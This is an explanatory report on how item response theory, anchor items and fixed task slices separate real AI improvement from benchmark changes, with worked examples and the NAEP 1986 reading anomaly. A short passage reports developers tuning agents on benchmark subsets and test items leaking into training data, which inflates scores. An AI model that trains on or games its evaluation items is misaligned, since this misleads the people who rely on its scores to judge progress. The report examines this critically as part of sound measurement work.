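# Telling a better system from a changed test: anchor items, item response theory and comparable scores in adaptive benchmarks

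## Benchmarks that change and the basics of item response theory

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. AI developers use benchmarks to tell whether a new system is better than an old one. The comparison is simple as long as the tasks stay the same, but many benchmarks now change every few months. Suppose last year's agent and this year's agent both scored 60% on a benchmark for software agents (language models that write and run code on their own), but its maintainers replaced half the tasks in between. We can't tell from the two scores whether the new agent is better. It may be no better than the old one. It may be much better, solving 80% of the tasks that stayed and 40% of some much harder new ones. Or it may be worse, but tested on easier tasks.

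School examiners faced this problem long before AI developers did, because each year's candidates usually sit a different paper from the previous year's. One of their answers was item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that describe the test taker and the question separately. In IRT, an item is one task together with its scoring rule. A form is the set of items in one version of a test, and the item bank is the pool from which forms come. In this report, "policy" means the system under evaluation at a given time, meaning the model's weights together with its prompts, tools and memory.

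### Why benchmarks change

Benchmarks most often change because they become saturated, meaning that nearly every policy solves nearly every item and the score no longer separates them. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks built from real GitHub issues, became saturated, and developers have been moving to the harder SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, also switched its dashboard, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains.

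Answers also leak into training data. The original SWE-bench issues have been public since the end of 2023, so later models may have been trained on them. SWE-rebench, a newer benchmark from the company Nebius, cites this risk as one reason it was created. Other items turn out to be faulty. LiveBench (2024), a benchmark with automatically scored questions, withdrew a reasoning sub-task in June 2024 because ambiguous parsing of the answers produced misleading results.

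Some agents also train on their tests, directly or indirectly. According to SWE-rebench, developers often tune the software around a model on subsets of SWE-bench itself. The problem is worse with systems that improve themselves. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) describe a closed loop in which a model gathers or generates its own training data, learns from it and evaluates the result, and they argue that static benchmarks quickly go out of date in such a loop. If the benchmark's items get into the training data, a rising score may mean only that the model has practised those items.

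### Four kinds of change

Replacing items is the most visible kind of change. SWE-rebench scores models on recent GitHub issues, using a window that moves every month. On its leaderboard (SWE-rebench, 2026), Kimi K2 Thinking rose from 43.8% in January 2026 to 57.4% in February, and Kimi K2.5 rose from 37.9% to 58.5%. The models themselves probably did not improve, since both kept their names and presumably their weights. In the same update that brought in new tasks, the maintainers also removed a limit of 80 steps per task, dropped a worked demonstration from the prompt, and for some tasks began to supply the names and signatures of the functions that the tests call. Because the items and working conditions changed together, we cannot tell from these figures how much each contributed to the gains. Subtracting a constant would not make the two months comparable, because one model gained about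 14 points and the other about 21. Andriushchenko (2026), in *SWE-rebench leaderboard*, counted 860 tasks in June, with new batches still arriving every month.

LiveBench does the same thing more gradually. Its maintainers planned to replace about a sixth of the questions in each monthly update, which would refresh the whole test in roughly half a year. *LiveBench* (2024) records 132 replacements out of 1,000 questions in the second update, and *Position* (2026) still described the same schedule in May. Each release has its own fixed task set and judging rubric, as Epoch AI's *LiveBench* points out, so comparing two models is fair within a release but may not be across releases.

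A benchmark can also change when different policies get different items from the same bank. This can happen almost by accident. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on the research group's machines. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 before later releases went back to all 500. A score of 75% on 477 tasks could correspond to anything from about 71.6% to 76.2% on the full set, so the missing tasks could reverse the order of models whose scores are a point apart. Fluid Benchmarking deliberately gives policies different items, choosing each one based on the policy's answers so far.

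The harness can change too. A harness is the software around a model that sets which tools it can reach, what it remembers between requests and how its context is managed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On ARC-AGI-3, a test made of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a "provider adapter" that preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The weights and the benchmark were the same. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had struggled partly because the harness discarded its reasoning and cut off old context, and OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports the effect of changing both. ARC Prize now labels the two harnesses and publishes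 their results separately. This is still necessary because *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported 100% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra in December 2026, again only with the adapter.

A policy includes its tools and memory, so strictly speaking a new harness makes a new policy, but leaderboards usually print only the model's name. Benchmarks also change harnesses with little publicity. On 8 July 2026 Android Bench, a coding benchmark, moved to a new framework called Harbor, and Android Developers' *Changelog* (2026) lists several new models and several archived ones under the same date.

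Finally, the scorer can change while the questions and the models stay the same. MMLU, an older test with 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, is a fairly clean example because two public leaderboards scored it differently. The Open LLM Leaderboard stored the probability that a model assigned to the right option, whereas HELM, a Stanford project, stored only whether the model's answer was right. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, compared 22 models that appear on both. The models' ability estimates tended to be higher when based on HELM's records. When they counted the most probable option as the model's answer, the Open LLM Leaderboard's accuracy came much closer to HELM's. The scoring rule therefore probably explains a substantial part of the gap, though the prompts also differed.

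Live leaderboards also change their scoring rules. Arena ranks models by the votes of people who compare two answers, and on 26 October 2026 it began counting image comparisons made in its Agent Mode towards the image ranking (Arena, *Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). That probably changes the mix of both requests and votes. When a language model is the judge, updating it can shift every score at once.

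### The one- and two-parameter models

An average score treats all items as interchangeable, and Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, remarks that this is almost never true of real tests. IRT gives each item its own numbers instead. In the simplest version a policy has an ability, written θ, and an item has a difficulty, written b. Both sit on the same scale, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the distance between them:

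P(correct) = logistic(θ − b), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

This is the one-parameter logistic model, also called the Rasch model. A policy whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of succeeding on it. That chance rises towards 100% as ability increases above the difficulty and falls towards 0% as ability drops below it.

The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, a, for each item:

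P(correct) = logistic(a(θ − b)).

Discrimination is the steepness of the curve. An item with a high a goes from "almost nobody solves it" to "almost everybody solves it" over a short stretch of ability. An item with a near zero has about the same success rate for weak and strong policies, perhaps because the answer key is wrong or the question is ambiguous. (Notation varies. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, write the bracket as d + aθ, which is the same model with d = −ab, while Takayama and Shimizu multiply a by a constant of 1.702, so discriminations from different papers may not be on the same footing.)

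For example, one policy might have ability θ = 0 and a stronger one θ = 1, while an easy item has difficulty b = −1 and a hard item b = 2. If the hard item has a = 1, the stronger policy's distance from it is 1 − 2 = −1, so its probability of success is 1 / (1 + e), or about 0.27. The other three probabilities are calculated the same way.

| Item | Weaker policy (θ = 0) | Stronger policy (θ = 1) |
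|---|---|---|
| Easy (b = −1), a = 1 | 73% | 88% |
| Hard (b = 2), a = 1 | 12% | 27% |
| Easy (b = −1), a = 2 | 88% | 98% |
| Hard (b = 2), a = 2 | 2% | 12% |

The last two rows show that doubling the discrimination, a, shrinks the gap between the policies from about 15 points to about 10, because a steep item separates policies best near its difficulty and poorly far from it. If the item is at b = 0.5, halfway between the two policies, doubling a widens the gap from 24 points to 46.

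A three-parameter model adds a minimum probability of answering correctly, to account for lucky guesses. This would be about 25% on a question with four options. The two-parameter model is enough for most of what follows.

### Logits

The unit of this scale is the logit. If p is the chance of a correct answer, the odds are p / (1 − p), and the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. The logit equals θ − b in the one-parameter model and a(θ − b) in the two-parameter model.

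A gain of one logit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. The equivalent gain in percentage points depends on where the policy starts: one logit takes it from 50% to 73%, but from 95% to only about 98%. A gain of three points near the top of a benchmark can therefore be as large, in logits, as a gain of 23 points in the middle. Federiakin sees the logit scale's unit as a main attraction of IRT because it makes the differences between policies meaningful, whereas average scores only rank them. The differences are meaningful only to the extent that the model fits the data. The scale also has no natural zero, because adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the predictions.

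### Local independence and a single ability

To estimate θ from a set of answers, we multiply the probabilities of the individual answers. This is valid only under local independence, which means that among policies of the same ability, success on one item carries no information about success on another. Answers will still be correlated across policies of different ability, since strong policies tend to get both items right, but local independence assumes that ability accounts for all of that correlation.

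Standard item response models assume that a test-taker's answers to different items are independent, given their ability. *Bayesian analysis of dynamic item response models in educational testing* (2013) lists students' health and emotional state on the day among the causes of violations, and cites models built for testlets, which are groups of related items such as several questions on one text. Agents' results can also be dependent, because a network fault can spoil a whole batch of runs, or because several tasks come from one code repository that the agent handles well. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of two items, its chance of solving both is 25% if the results are independent, but could be close to 50% if both depend on understanding the same file. A statistical model that ignores this dependence counts the same evidence twice and gives too small a margin of error.

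The models above also assume that one number is enough to describe a policy. If an agent gets better at Python and worse at Go, a single θ can't represent both changes. Multidimensional versions give each test taker several abilities, and Chen and colleagues treat the single-ability model as a special case of them. Takayama and Shimizu used a simpler approach for MMLU and fitted a separate model for each subject, but the resulting 57 ability scales are not comparable with one another.

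### Accuracy and ability

Accuracy is the share of items that a policy got right on a particular form. Ability is the position on the scale that best explains those answers, given the properties of the items. The two agents at 60% show the difference. With the one-parameter items from the table, the weaker policy has an expected score of 60% on a form of 79 easy items and 21 hard ones. If hard items replace 25 of the easy ones, the stronger policy's expected score on the new form is also 60%, although the two policies' abilities differ by one logit. Chen and colleagues write that total scores suit test takers who answer the same items, but are less powerful, or sometimes unusable, when the items differ.

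Two policies can have the same accuracy but different ability estimates, even on a shared form. In the two-parameter model, when the item properties are already known, the ability estimate depends on the sum of the discriminations of the items that the policy solved. For example, a test might have two items, both at difficulty 0, the first with a = 2 and the second with a = 0.5. A policy that solves only the first item and a policy that solves only the second both have an accuracy of 50%, but their ability estimates are about +0.86 and −0.86 respectively.

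On a shared form, neither of these two models automatically gives more credit for a correct answer to a harder item. The one-parameter model gives any two policies with the same number of correct answers the same ability estimate, whichever items they solved. This differs from Federiakin's natural suggestion that correct answers to more difficult items should "count more". Difficulty becomes important when the forms differ.

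Real data show the same difference between accuracy and ability. In MMLU's high-school government and politics questions, Takayama and Shimizu found that models with similar average scores fell into separate bands of estimated ability. Most models in the upper band were derived from Mistral. When they weighted the items by discrimination, the bands almost coincided. They point out that this follows from how the item response model estimates ability, so it does not prove that the model families are alike. They also use "ability" to mean only performance within one benchmark and one evaluation protocol, which seems the right way to read θ in general.

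### From school tests to language models

Item response theory (IRT) took shape in the 1950s and 1960s. Frederic Lord of the Educational Testing Service in the United States published early work in 1953, and the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch set out the one-parameter model in 1960. In 1968, Allan Birnbaum published two- and three-parameter models, and Lord and Melvin Novick published a general framework. Large international school assessments such as PISA now use IRT, as Chen and colleagues recount.

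Researchers began using item response theory to evaluate language systems in the 2010s. Takayama and Shimizu cite Lalor and colleagues (2016) as a precedent for comparing people and machines, and Rodriguez and colleagues (2021) as one for evaluating models. But according to Federiakin, classical test theory, the older approach based on total scores, still seems to dominate benchmarking.

Part of the reason is a shortage of test takers. Calibration, the step that estimates each item's difficulty and discrimination, needs answers from many models, and a benchmark may have results from only a few dozen. The MMLU analysis had 6,544 model entries, which is exceptional, and many of them are presumably variants of one another. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the error in the item estimates shrank with the square root of the number of models, so halving the error takes four times as many models,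 and repeated runs of the same model do not count as additional ones.

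## Why improvement and task change cannot be separated from scores alone

Most college testing programmes adjust scores for the difficulty of the test form, as Kolen (1988) notes in a teaching module on linking and equating, the methods that make scores from different forms comparable. AI leaderboards, however, mostly report raw percentages.

### Four success rates, two of them known

Take again the two agents that both scored 60%, last year's on last year's tasks and this year's on a partly new set. Each agent could in principle attempt each set, so there are four success rates. Suppose someone ran all four combinations and found this:

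| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 60% | 35% |
| New policy | 80% | 60% |

A leaderboard normally has only the diagonal, where the old policy scores 60% on the old tasks and the new policy scores 60% on the new ones. The other two cells stay empty because few people run a new policy on retired tasks, or an old policy on tasks that appeared after it. The full table shows that the new policy is better and the new tasks are harder, but these changes cancel on the diagonal, so performance looks unchanged.

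The new policy scores 20 points higher than the old one on the old tasks and 25 points higher on the new tasks. We can split the overall change of zero in two ways. If we improve the policy first and then swap the tasks, the steps are +20 and −20. If we swap the tasks first, they are −25 and +25. Neither order is more correct, so even someone who knows all four scores can't give a single figure in percentage points for the improvement.

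On the logit scale, the two gains are nearly the same, at about one logit each. Going from 60% to 80% is a move from 0.41 to 1.39 logits, a gain of 0.98. On the new tasks, the policy goes from 35% to 60%, or from −0.62 to 0.41 logits, a gain of 1.02. The difference between 20 and 25 points therefore came from the percentage scale. The size of an improvement depends on the unit as well as on the tasks.

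But the logit of an average score is only a rough guide to ability. Suppose half the items have difficulty −2 and half have difficulty 2. If a policy's ability rises from 0 to 1, its average score rises from 50% to 61%, and the logit of that average rises by only 0.45. To recover the full gain of one logit, we need the answers to the individual items.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, describe the dependence on tasks more generally. They place items on a difficulty axis z from 0 to 1 and write s(z) for a policy's success rate at difficulty z. A benchmark score is then the average of s(z) over the benchmark's own distribution of difficulties, ν. The gain between two policies on one benchmark is the average of Δ(z) = s_new(z) − s_old(z) over the same distribution. If the benchmark changes too, the same notation gives

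new score − old score = ∫ Δ(z) dν_new(z) + ∫ s_old(z) d(ν_new − ν_old)(z).

The first integral is the improvement, measured on the new tasks (+25 points in the table). The second is how much the old policy's score would have changed if only the tasks had changed (−25 points). The leaderboard shows only their sum, which is zero here.

Sun and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the choice of tasks can distort a gain. If Δ changes by at most L per unit of difficulty, then the gains measured on two distributions of difficulty differ by at most L times the distance between the distributions. This distance is how far, on average, items must move along the difficulty axis to turn one distribution into the other. They estimated item difficulties for 25 popular benchmarks and found that ten were at least 0.10 away from an even spread. With L = 1, a distance of 0.10 could change a gain by up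 to 10 points. A benchmark can also miss an improvement altogether if the policy improved only in a range of difficulty where the benchmark has no items, and repeating the runs doesn't fix this.

The mix of subjects in a benchmark matters as well as its difficulty. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 on 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, sampling ten answers per question. The newer model gained 1.6 points overall. More than half the questions could not be used to detect change, because the models nearly always or nearly never got them right. Of the rest, Llama 3.1 did reliably better on 34% and reliably worse on 28%. It did worse than Llama 3 in physics, while a newer version of Qwen did worse than its predecessor in law. A revised benchmark with more physics questions might therefore have shown Llama 3.1 as worse than Llama 3, even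 if the models and the average difficulty stayed the same.

### Shifting and stretching the scale

Item response theory can't fill in the empty cells by itself, even though it gives ability and difficulty separate numbers. A short piece of algebra shows why.

In the two-parameter model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on a(θ − b). Pick any positive number A and any number B. Replace every ability θ with Aθ + B, every difficulty b with Ab + B, and every discrimination a with a/A. The quantity in the model becomes

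(a/A) × [(Aθ + B) − (Ab + B)] = (a/A) × A(θ − b) = a(θ − b).

B cancels inside the bracket, and A cancels against the new discrimination. Every predicted probability is unchanged, so no set of answers, however large, can distinguish the old numbers from the new ones, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the temperature. *Accounting for Measurement Bias* (2025), a paper on ranking countries in school assessments, proves for a related model that only linear changes of this kind preserve the predictions. As long as the shape of the response curve stays fixed, shifting and stretching the scale are the only changes that do so.

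This freedom is harmless within a single test, and a convention removes it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts whole benchmarks on one scale in much the same way, and fixes the scale by setting the difficulty of the commonsense test WinoGrande to 0 and its slope to 1.

If two forms have no items or policies in common, the likelihood (the probability of all the observed answers, given the parameters) is a product of two factors, one containing only the old policies and items and the other only the new ones. We can therefore apply one A and B to the old factor and a different A and B to the new one without changing the product. A convention fixes one pair, but the other pair, which determines how this year's scale relates to last year's, remains free.

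The 60/60 case illustrates this. In the one-parameter model, an old policy with an ability of 0 scores 60% if all the old items have a difficulty of −0.41. Each row below fits the new score of 60% equally well.

| Ability of new policy | Difficulty of new items | New policy on old tasks | Old policy on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 80% | 36% |
| 0 | −0.41 | 60% | 60% |
| −1 | −1.41 | 36% | 80% |

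In the top row, the policy has improved by a logit and the tasks have become harder by a logit, roughly as in the first table. In the middle row, nothing has changed. In the bottom row, the policy has got worse and the tasks have become easier. The rows differ only in the two cells that nobody observed. Adding more new items or running the new policy more often would make the 60% estimate more precise, but would not rule out any of the three rows.

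In the two-parameter model, the unit of the ability scale is also arbitrary. A one-unit gap between two policies last year may therefore not represent the same difference in ability as a one-unit gap between two others this year.

Analysts typically set the average ability to 0 and its variance to 1, as Chen and colleagues note in their review of IRT, which makes it easy to mistake improvement for a change in the items. Suppose someone does this separately for each of two years, and every policy gains one logit in between. The average ability is 0 in both calibrations, and the items look one logit easier than they are. If the spread of the policies' abilities has also halved, the second calibration doubles the differences between them. The software gives no warning, because the model fits each year's data well.

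### What connects two forms

Whether the freedom goes away depends on which policies attempted which items. These attempts form a network in which each policy and each item is a dot, and a line joins each policy to every item it attempted. The network is connected if every dot can be reached from every other along the lines. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) prove in *Statistical Inference for Noisy Incomplete Binary Matrix* that, for the one-parameter model, a connected network is necessary and sufficient to determine all abilities and difficulties, apart from one overall shift that a convention fixes. If the network is in separate pieces, like the two formed by the diagonal of the first table, comparisons work only within each piece.

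The connection can be indirect. Chen and colleagues apply the same model to votes in the US Senate, treating senators as test takers and bills as items. They can compare how conservative Marco Rubio and Judd Gregg were, although the two never served at the same time, because the overlapping terms of other senators link the years. This comparison assumes that those other senators did not change their positions in the meantime. The gaps in the data can also be large and systematic. In one of their simulations, 5,000 test takers in five groups each answered only 100 of 200 items, in fixed blocks, and the ability estimates were as accurate as when half the answers were missing at random.

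The benchmark scale of Ho and colleagues relies on something similar. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks so that the remaining ones would overlap more. The WinoGrande convention sets the scale's zero point, but the overlapping models make it possible to compare a model tested only on old benchmarks with one tested only on new ones.

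For the two-parameter model, a link has to fix both the stretch A and the shift B. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026) states this requirement in general terms as fixing relative scale and relative location. A single shared item can do both in principle, if enough policies attempted it in each period, because its discrimination fixes A and its difficulty fixes B. If we link through shared policies instead, we need at least two of different ability, because each policy's ability gives only one equation for the two unknowns.

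A connected network can still give imprecise comparisons. Suppose an old and a new policy share 100 items, each solves about half of them, and no other policy has attempted those items. Under the one-parameter model, the standard error of the difference in ability is then about 0.28 logits, which is small enough to detect a gain of one logit. With 20 shared items it is about 0.63, and the same gain could easily be noise. Unshared items don't help, however many there are, because each has its own unknown difficulty.

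Every link also rests on an assumption that can't be fully checked from the answers alone. A handbook chapter by Moses describes how testing programmes collect data for linking and what each method requires (Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*). These methods and their requirements apply fairly directly to benchmarks.

Using shared items to compare periods assumes that a policy of a given ability has the same chance of success on them in both. If the answers to all the shared items leak and each item becomes one logit easier for the new policies, the results look exactly as they would if those policies had gained one logit of ability. *Differential Item Functioning* makes the same point about groups of test takers, that responses show how item difficulties have changed relative to one another but not whether there has been a shift common to all of them. Someone therefore has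 to decide which items kept the same difficulty before estimating A and B from them.

Shared policies avoid that problem, because re-running an old policy on the new tasks fills in one of the empty cells directly. The policy must stay the same, including its prompts, tools and memory. Moses warns about fatigue, learning and the order of the forms when one group of people takes both. Fatigue presumably doesn't affect a language model, but an agent that keeps its memory between tasks can carry what it learns from one form to the next.

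Testing programmes can also compare forms that share no items or test takers, by assigning people to the forms at random. The two groups then have the same average ability, apart from chance, so a difference in scores reflects a difference between the forms. This works for people who sit a test in the same season. Treating last year's and this year's policies as two such groups would assume that there has been no progress, which is what we wanted to find out.

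A benchmark maintainer can make the opposite assumption, that new tasks are as hard as old ones because they come from the same kind of source. A score of 60% on the old tasks followed by 60% on the new ones then means no improvement. The assumption seems a reasonable approximation for some collections of tasks, but it needs checking, and it fails as soon as a filter removes tasks that are too easy for current models.

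Information about the items can also supplement, or even replace, test takers' responses in linking a new test to an existing scale, as Mislevy, Sheehan and Wingersky (1992) showed in *How to Equate Tests with Little or No Data*. For AI tasks, an obvious candidate is how long people take to complete them. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tie the difficulty scale to human completion time because the scale alone has no meaning in human terms. This works to the extent that the outside information predicts difficulty for the policies being tested.

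### Choosing tasks at the policy's own frontier

The assumption that tasks are equally hard fails most completely when maintainers choose tasks based on the policy's own results. They have good reason to do so, because items a policy solves about half the time provide the most information about its ability, while those it always or never solves provide little. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, search for such informative items with a reward of 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, where p is the policy's pass rate. The reward is 1 at a pass rate of 50% and 0 at either extreme.

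The trouble is easy to see in the one-parameter model. A rule that aims for 50% picks items with b close to θ. If the policy's ability now rises by g, the rule picks items that are harder by g, and the chance of success is

logistic((θ + g) − (b + g)) = logistic(θ − b),

which is 50% again. The score stays near the rule's target whatever g is. In the two-by-two table, the selection rule has fixed the diagonal in advance, and the improvement shows up only in the difficulty of the items, which a percentage leaves out. Wang and colleagues keep hold of it by running their items on a fixed panel of nine reference models, so that each item's difficulty comes from policies that don't change. (If the environment itself reacts to the policy during a task, even "the same item" becomes hard to define.)

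Some training methods deliberately adjust the difficulty of problems as the model improves. In *R-Zero* (2025), one copy of a model, the challenger, earns reward for writing problems at the edge of what another copy, the solver, can do. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) uses a similar pair. During training, the solver's accuracy drops sharply each time new questions arrive, at steps 11, 21, 31 and so on, probably because the questions got harder. Someone who saw only the scores at those steps might conclude that training was damaging the model.

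A related system, *D²Evo* (2026), measures the difficulty of its generated questions against both the current solver and the original base model, which never changes. From one round to the next, the questions stay mostly of medium difficulty for the current solver but get harder for the base model. Because the base model is a shared policy, its results reveal an increase in difficulty that the solver's own success rate hides. These results will stop being useful once the base model fails nearly all the questions, since they will no longer distinguish hard questions from harder ones.

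In a spring 2026 experiment, a developer did the same thing to a benchmark rather than to training data. Starting from ShoppingBench, the developer built a loop that keeps moving the tasks towards ones the current solver gets about half right. In the original benchmark, an agent searches a simulated shop with more than 2.5 million products and must meet a customer's conditions, such as a budget or the rules of a voucher. *ShoppingBench* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4.1 fully solved 48% of the 900 test tasks.

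The loop begins by sorting tasks according to the solver's average reward over a few attempts. Above 0.70 a task counts as saturated, at 0.02 or below it counts as out of reach, and anything in between is partly solved. The developer sorted the 900 tasks twice, with two different solvers:

| Solver | Attempts per task | Saturated | Partly solved | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2 | 336 | 181 | 383 |
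| Qwen 3.5 35B | 4 | 238 | 512 | 150 |

The number of tasks in the partly solved band nearly tripled, even though the 900 tasks were the same. The average scores were close, about 0.45 and 0.44, if both runs counted partial credit in the same way. So whether a task is partly solved depends on the solver as well as the task, and a benchmark made of such tasks reflects the solver's particular strengths and gaps. Some of the difference may also come from the number of attempts. With all-or-nothing scoring, a task that a solver completes half the time would have a 50% chance of landing in the middle band after two attempts and a 62.5% chance after four.

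Next, the loop generated variants of tasks near Qwen's boundary and rejected any variants that were trivial, impossible or uncheckable. It admitted 177 of 894 candidates, and the developer kept 150 of those as the new benchmark. Two stronger models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then attempted all 150 and succeeded in 47% and 67% of single tries. That comparison is fair because both models faced the same tasks.

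Scores from the next round wouldn't be comparable with this round's. If the loop builds another 150 tasks around a better solver and a newer model scores 47% on them, both the model and the tasks will have changed, and the scores alone can't separate the two effects. Qwen seems to have attempted both the original tasks and the admitted ones, which could help link the two sets. But the loop admitted tasks because Qwen partly solved them, so its results on those tasks had to fall in the middle band, and a usable link would need fresh runs. The developer acknowledged that comparing scores over time remained unsolved, and named anchor tasks, versioned slices and linking in the style of item response theory as possible ways to do it.

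## Comparing only on tasks that stay fixed

One way to avoid the problem is to measure progress only on tasks that don't change. Maintainers freeze a set of items, called a fixed slice, give it a version number, and score every policy on it in the same way. In the two-by-two table of success rates, the new policy leads the old one by 80% to 60% on the old tasks, and changes to the rest of the benchmark don't affect this comparison.

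Comparing policies on a fixed slice of tasks doesn't require estimating task difficulties, so two policies are enough, whereas calibration needs many more. We also don't have to assume that one number describes a policy, because the result is only a count of tasks. Anyone who doubts the result can read what each policy did on the tasks where they differ. The size of the gain still depends on which tasks are in the slice, but they count in the same way each time. A more elaborate method would probably add little for a developer who only wants to know whether this month's change to an agent helped.

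### The 1986 reading anomaly

The best-known failure of this method comes from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests national samples of American schoolchildren. Its staff wrote new questions for each assessment but repeated a core of old ones to establish trends, according to Stedman's *The NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessment* (2009). The 1986 reading results were implausible. Since 1984, the scores of 9- and 17-year-olds had dropped steeply, while those of 13-year-olds had risen slightly. The 17-year-olds appeared to have lost about two years' worth of growth.

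NAEP's executive director, Archie Lapointe, said that if the drops in reading scores were real, "the whole world would have recognized that we have a reading problem". *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reports other reasons for doubt. Scores in the other subjects looked normal, and neither test publishers nor state officials had seen a similar decline in their own reading tests. NAEP held back its report on reading trends.

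NAEP reused the 1984 questions in 1986, but much else about the assessment changed. Messick (1985), in *The 1986 NAEP Design*, lists a new definition of age eligibility, a single testing period in spring instead of three spread over the school year, and a test covering four subjects, including mathematics and science. The 1984 assessment had covered only reading and writing, so a reading question could now appear among quite different questions. Rothman (1988), in *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design*, reported that a review panel led by Edward Haertel of Stanford University also found that students took the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year and answered more background questions.

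NAEP's analysts first looked for a mistake. They also considered whether the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, on a day of testing, had upset some students. In *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They could not rule out the changes to the assessment as a cause, or estimate their effect from the existing data. The students and the testing conditions had changed together, as in the example of the two agents at 60%.

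To separate the effect of the changed test from a real change in reading, NAEP gave both the 1984 and the 1986 versions to students in 1988. Those students came from the same population in the same year, so any difference in results beyond chance had to come from the versions. If they scored six points lower on the 1986 version, for example, analysts could attribute six points of the fall between 1984 and 1986 to the test and only the rest to a change in reading. They could also compare the 1988 results on the 1984 version directly with the results from 1984.

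Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) published the analysis in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. It found a slight real decline between 1984 and 1986 at all three ages and a return to the 1984 level in 1988, according to *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990). The rest of the fall probably came from asking the old questions in a different context. The analysts still did not fully understand the 1986 results, and NAEP again left them out of its trend report. The analysis ended with the rule "When measuring change, do not change the measure," which is now associated with Albert Beaton.

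One member of Haertel's panel, the Harvard reading researcher Jeanne Chall, had disagreed, arguing that the declines were real and that schools' move away from phonics might have hurt weak readers among the 9-year-olds. Haertel replied that curricula don't change that fast. The recovery in 1988 seems to support him, since a harmful change in teaching would be unlikely to reverse itself within two years. But the panel also found a much wider gap between low and high scorers in 1986 than in 1984, which fits Chall's concern about weak readers. The majority thought that the new conditions might have hurt weaker students most. If so, adding the same number of points to everyone's 1986 score would not have corrected the distortion.

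### What has to stay fixed

NAEP's staff concluded that a question stays the same only if it is asked under the same conditions. NAEP's *Context Effects* (2008) acknowledges that a question's position, the questions around it and the time allowed always have some effect on the answers, although item response theory assumes that they have none. To measure small changes, NAEP therefore uses identical test forms and timing, and always presents the questions in a block together.

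Similar conditions affect agents' scores. Item order matters for an agent that keeps its memory between tasks. A time limit in minutes becomes stricter when the model's servers are busy. A limit on steps or tokens also matters. SWE-rebench removed its 80-step limit, and a change like that would spoil a comparison even if every task had stayed in the benchmark.

The harness is harder to classify because it can be part of the test or part of the policy. Two models should be compared in the same harness, but to measure the effect of rewriting a harness, one has to change it while keeping the limits on time, steps and money fixed. *EVOCOWORK* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach, using 240 office tasks to measure how well automatic methods improve an agent's harness when the model's weights don't change. It tests the original and revised harnesses on the same task versions,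 each with frozen input files, and uses the same inference budgets and judges for both.

A small change in scoring can also affect the results. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three successive generations of each of four open model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on five fixed slices of 200 questions about truthfulness, fairness and safety. From one generation to the next, scores rose or fell by an average of 8.00 points. Counting unreadable answers as wrong instead of leaving them out raised that average to 8.93 points, although the models' answers were the same.

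Most of that movement was probably real. In a simulation where nothing changed between generations, chance produced an average movement of 2.22 points. Nearly half of the observed changes were for the worse, and Qwen's score on a truthfulness test went from 42.5% to 51.3% and then to 24.7%. But the simulation treated the answers of successive models as independent, although every model had answered the same questions. Fan and colleagues had kept only the number of correct answers for each model, so they couldn't compare the models question by question.

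### Comparing the same items in pairs

Suppose an old and a new policy each attempt the same 200 items, with these results:

| | New policy solves it | New policy fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy solves it | 106 | 14 |
| Old policy fails it | 30 | 50 |

The old policy solved 120 items, or 60%, and the new one 136, or 68%. The 156 items on which they agree add nothing to the gain, which comes entirely from the 30 items that only the new policy solved and the 14 that only the old one solved. It is (30 − 14) / 200, or 8 percentage points. If n is the number of items, and g and l are the numbers gained and lost, the standard error of the gain is

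√(g + l − (g − l)² / n) / n = √(44 − 1.28) / 200 ≈ 0.033,

or about 3.3 points. A rough 95% range, two standard errors either way, runs from just under 2 points to about 14. So the new policy is probably better, though we can't say by how much. Another way to see this is to imagine that neither policy is better and each of the 44 disagreements is a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 14 would then happen only about 2% of the time.

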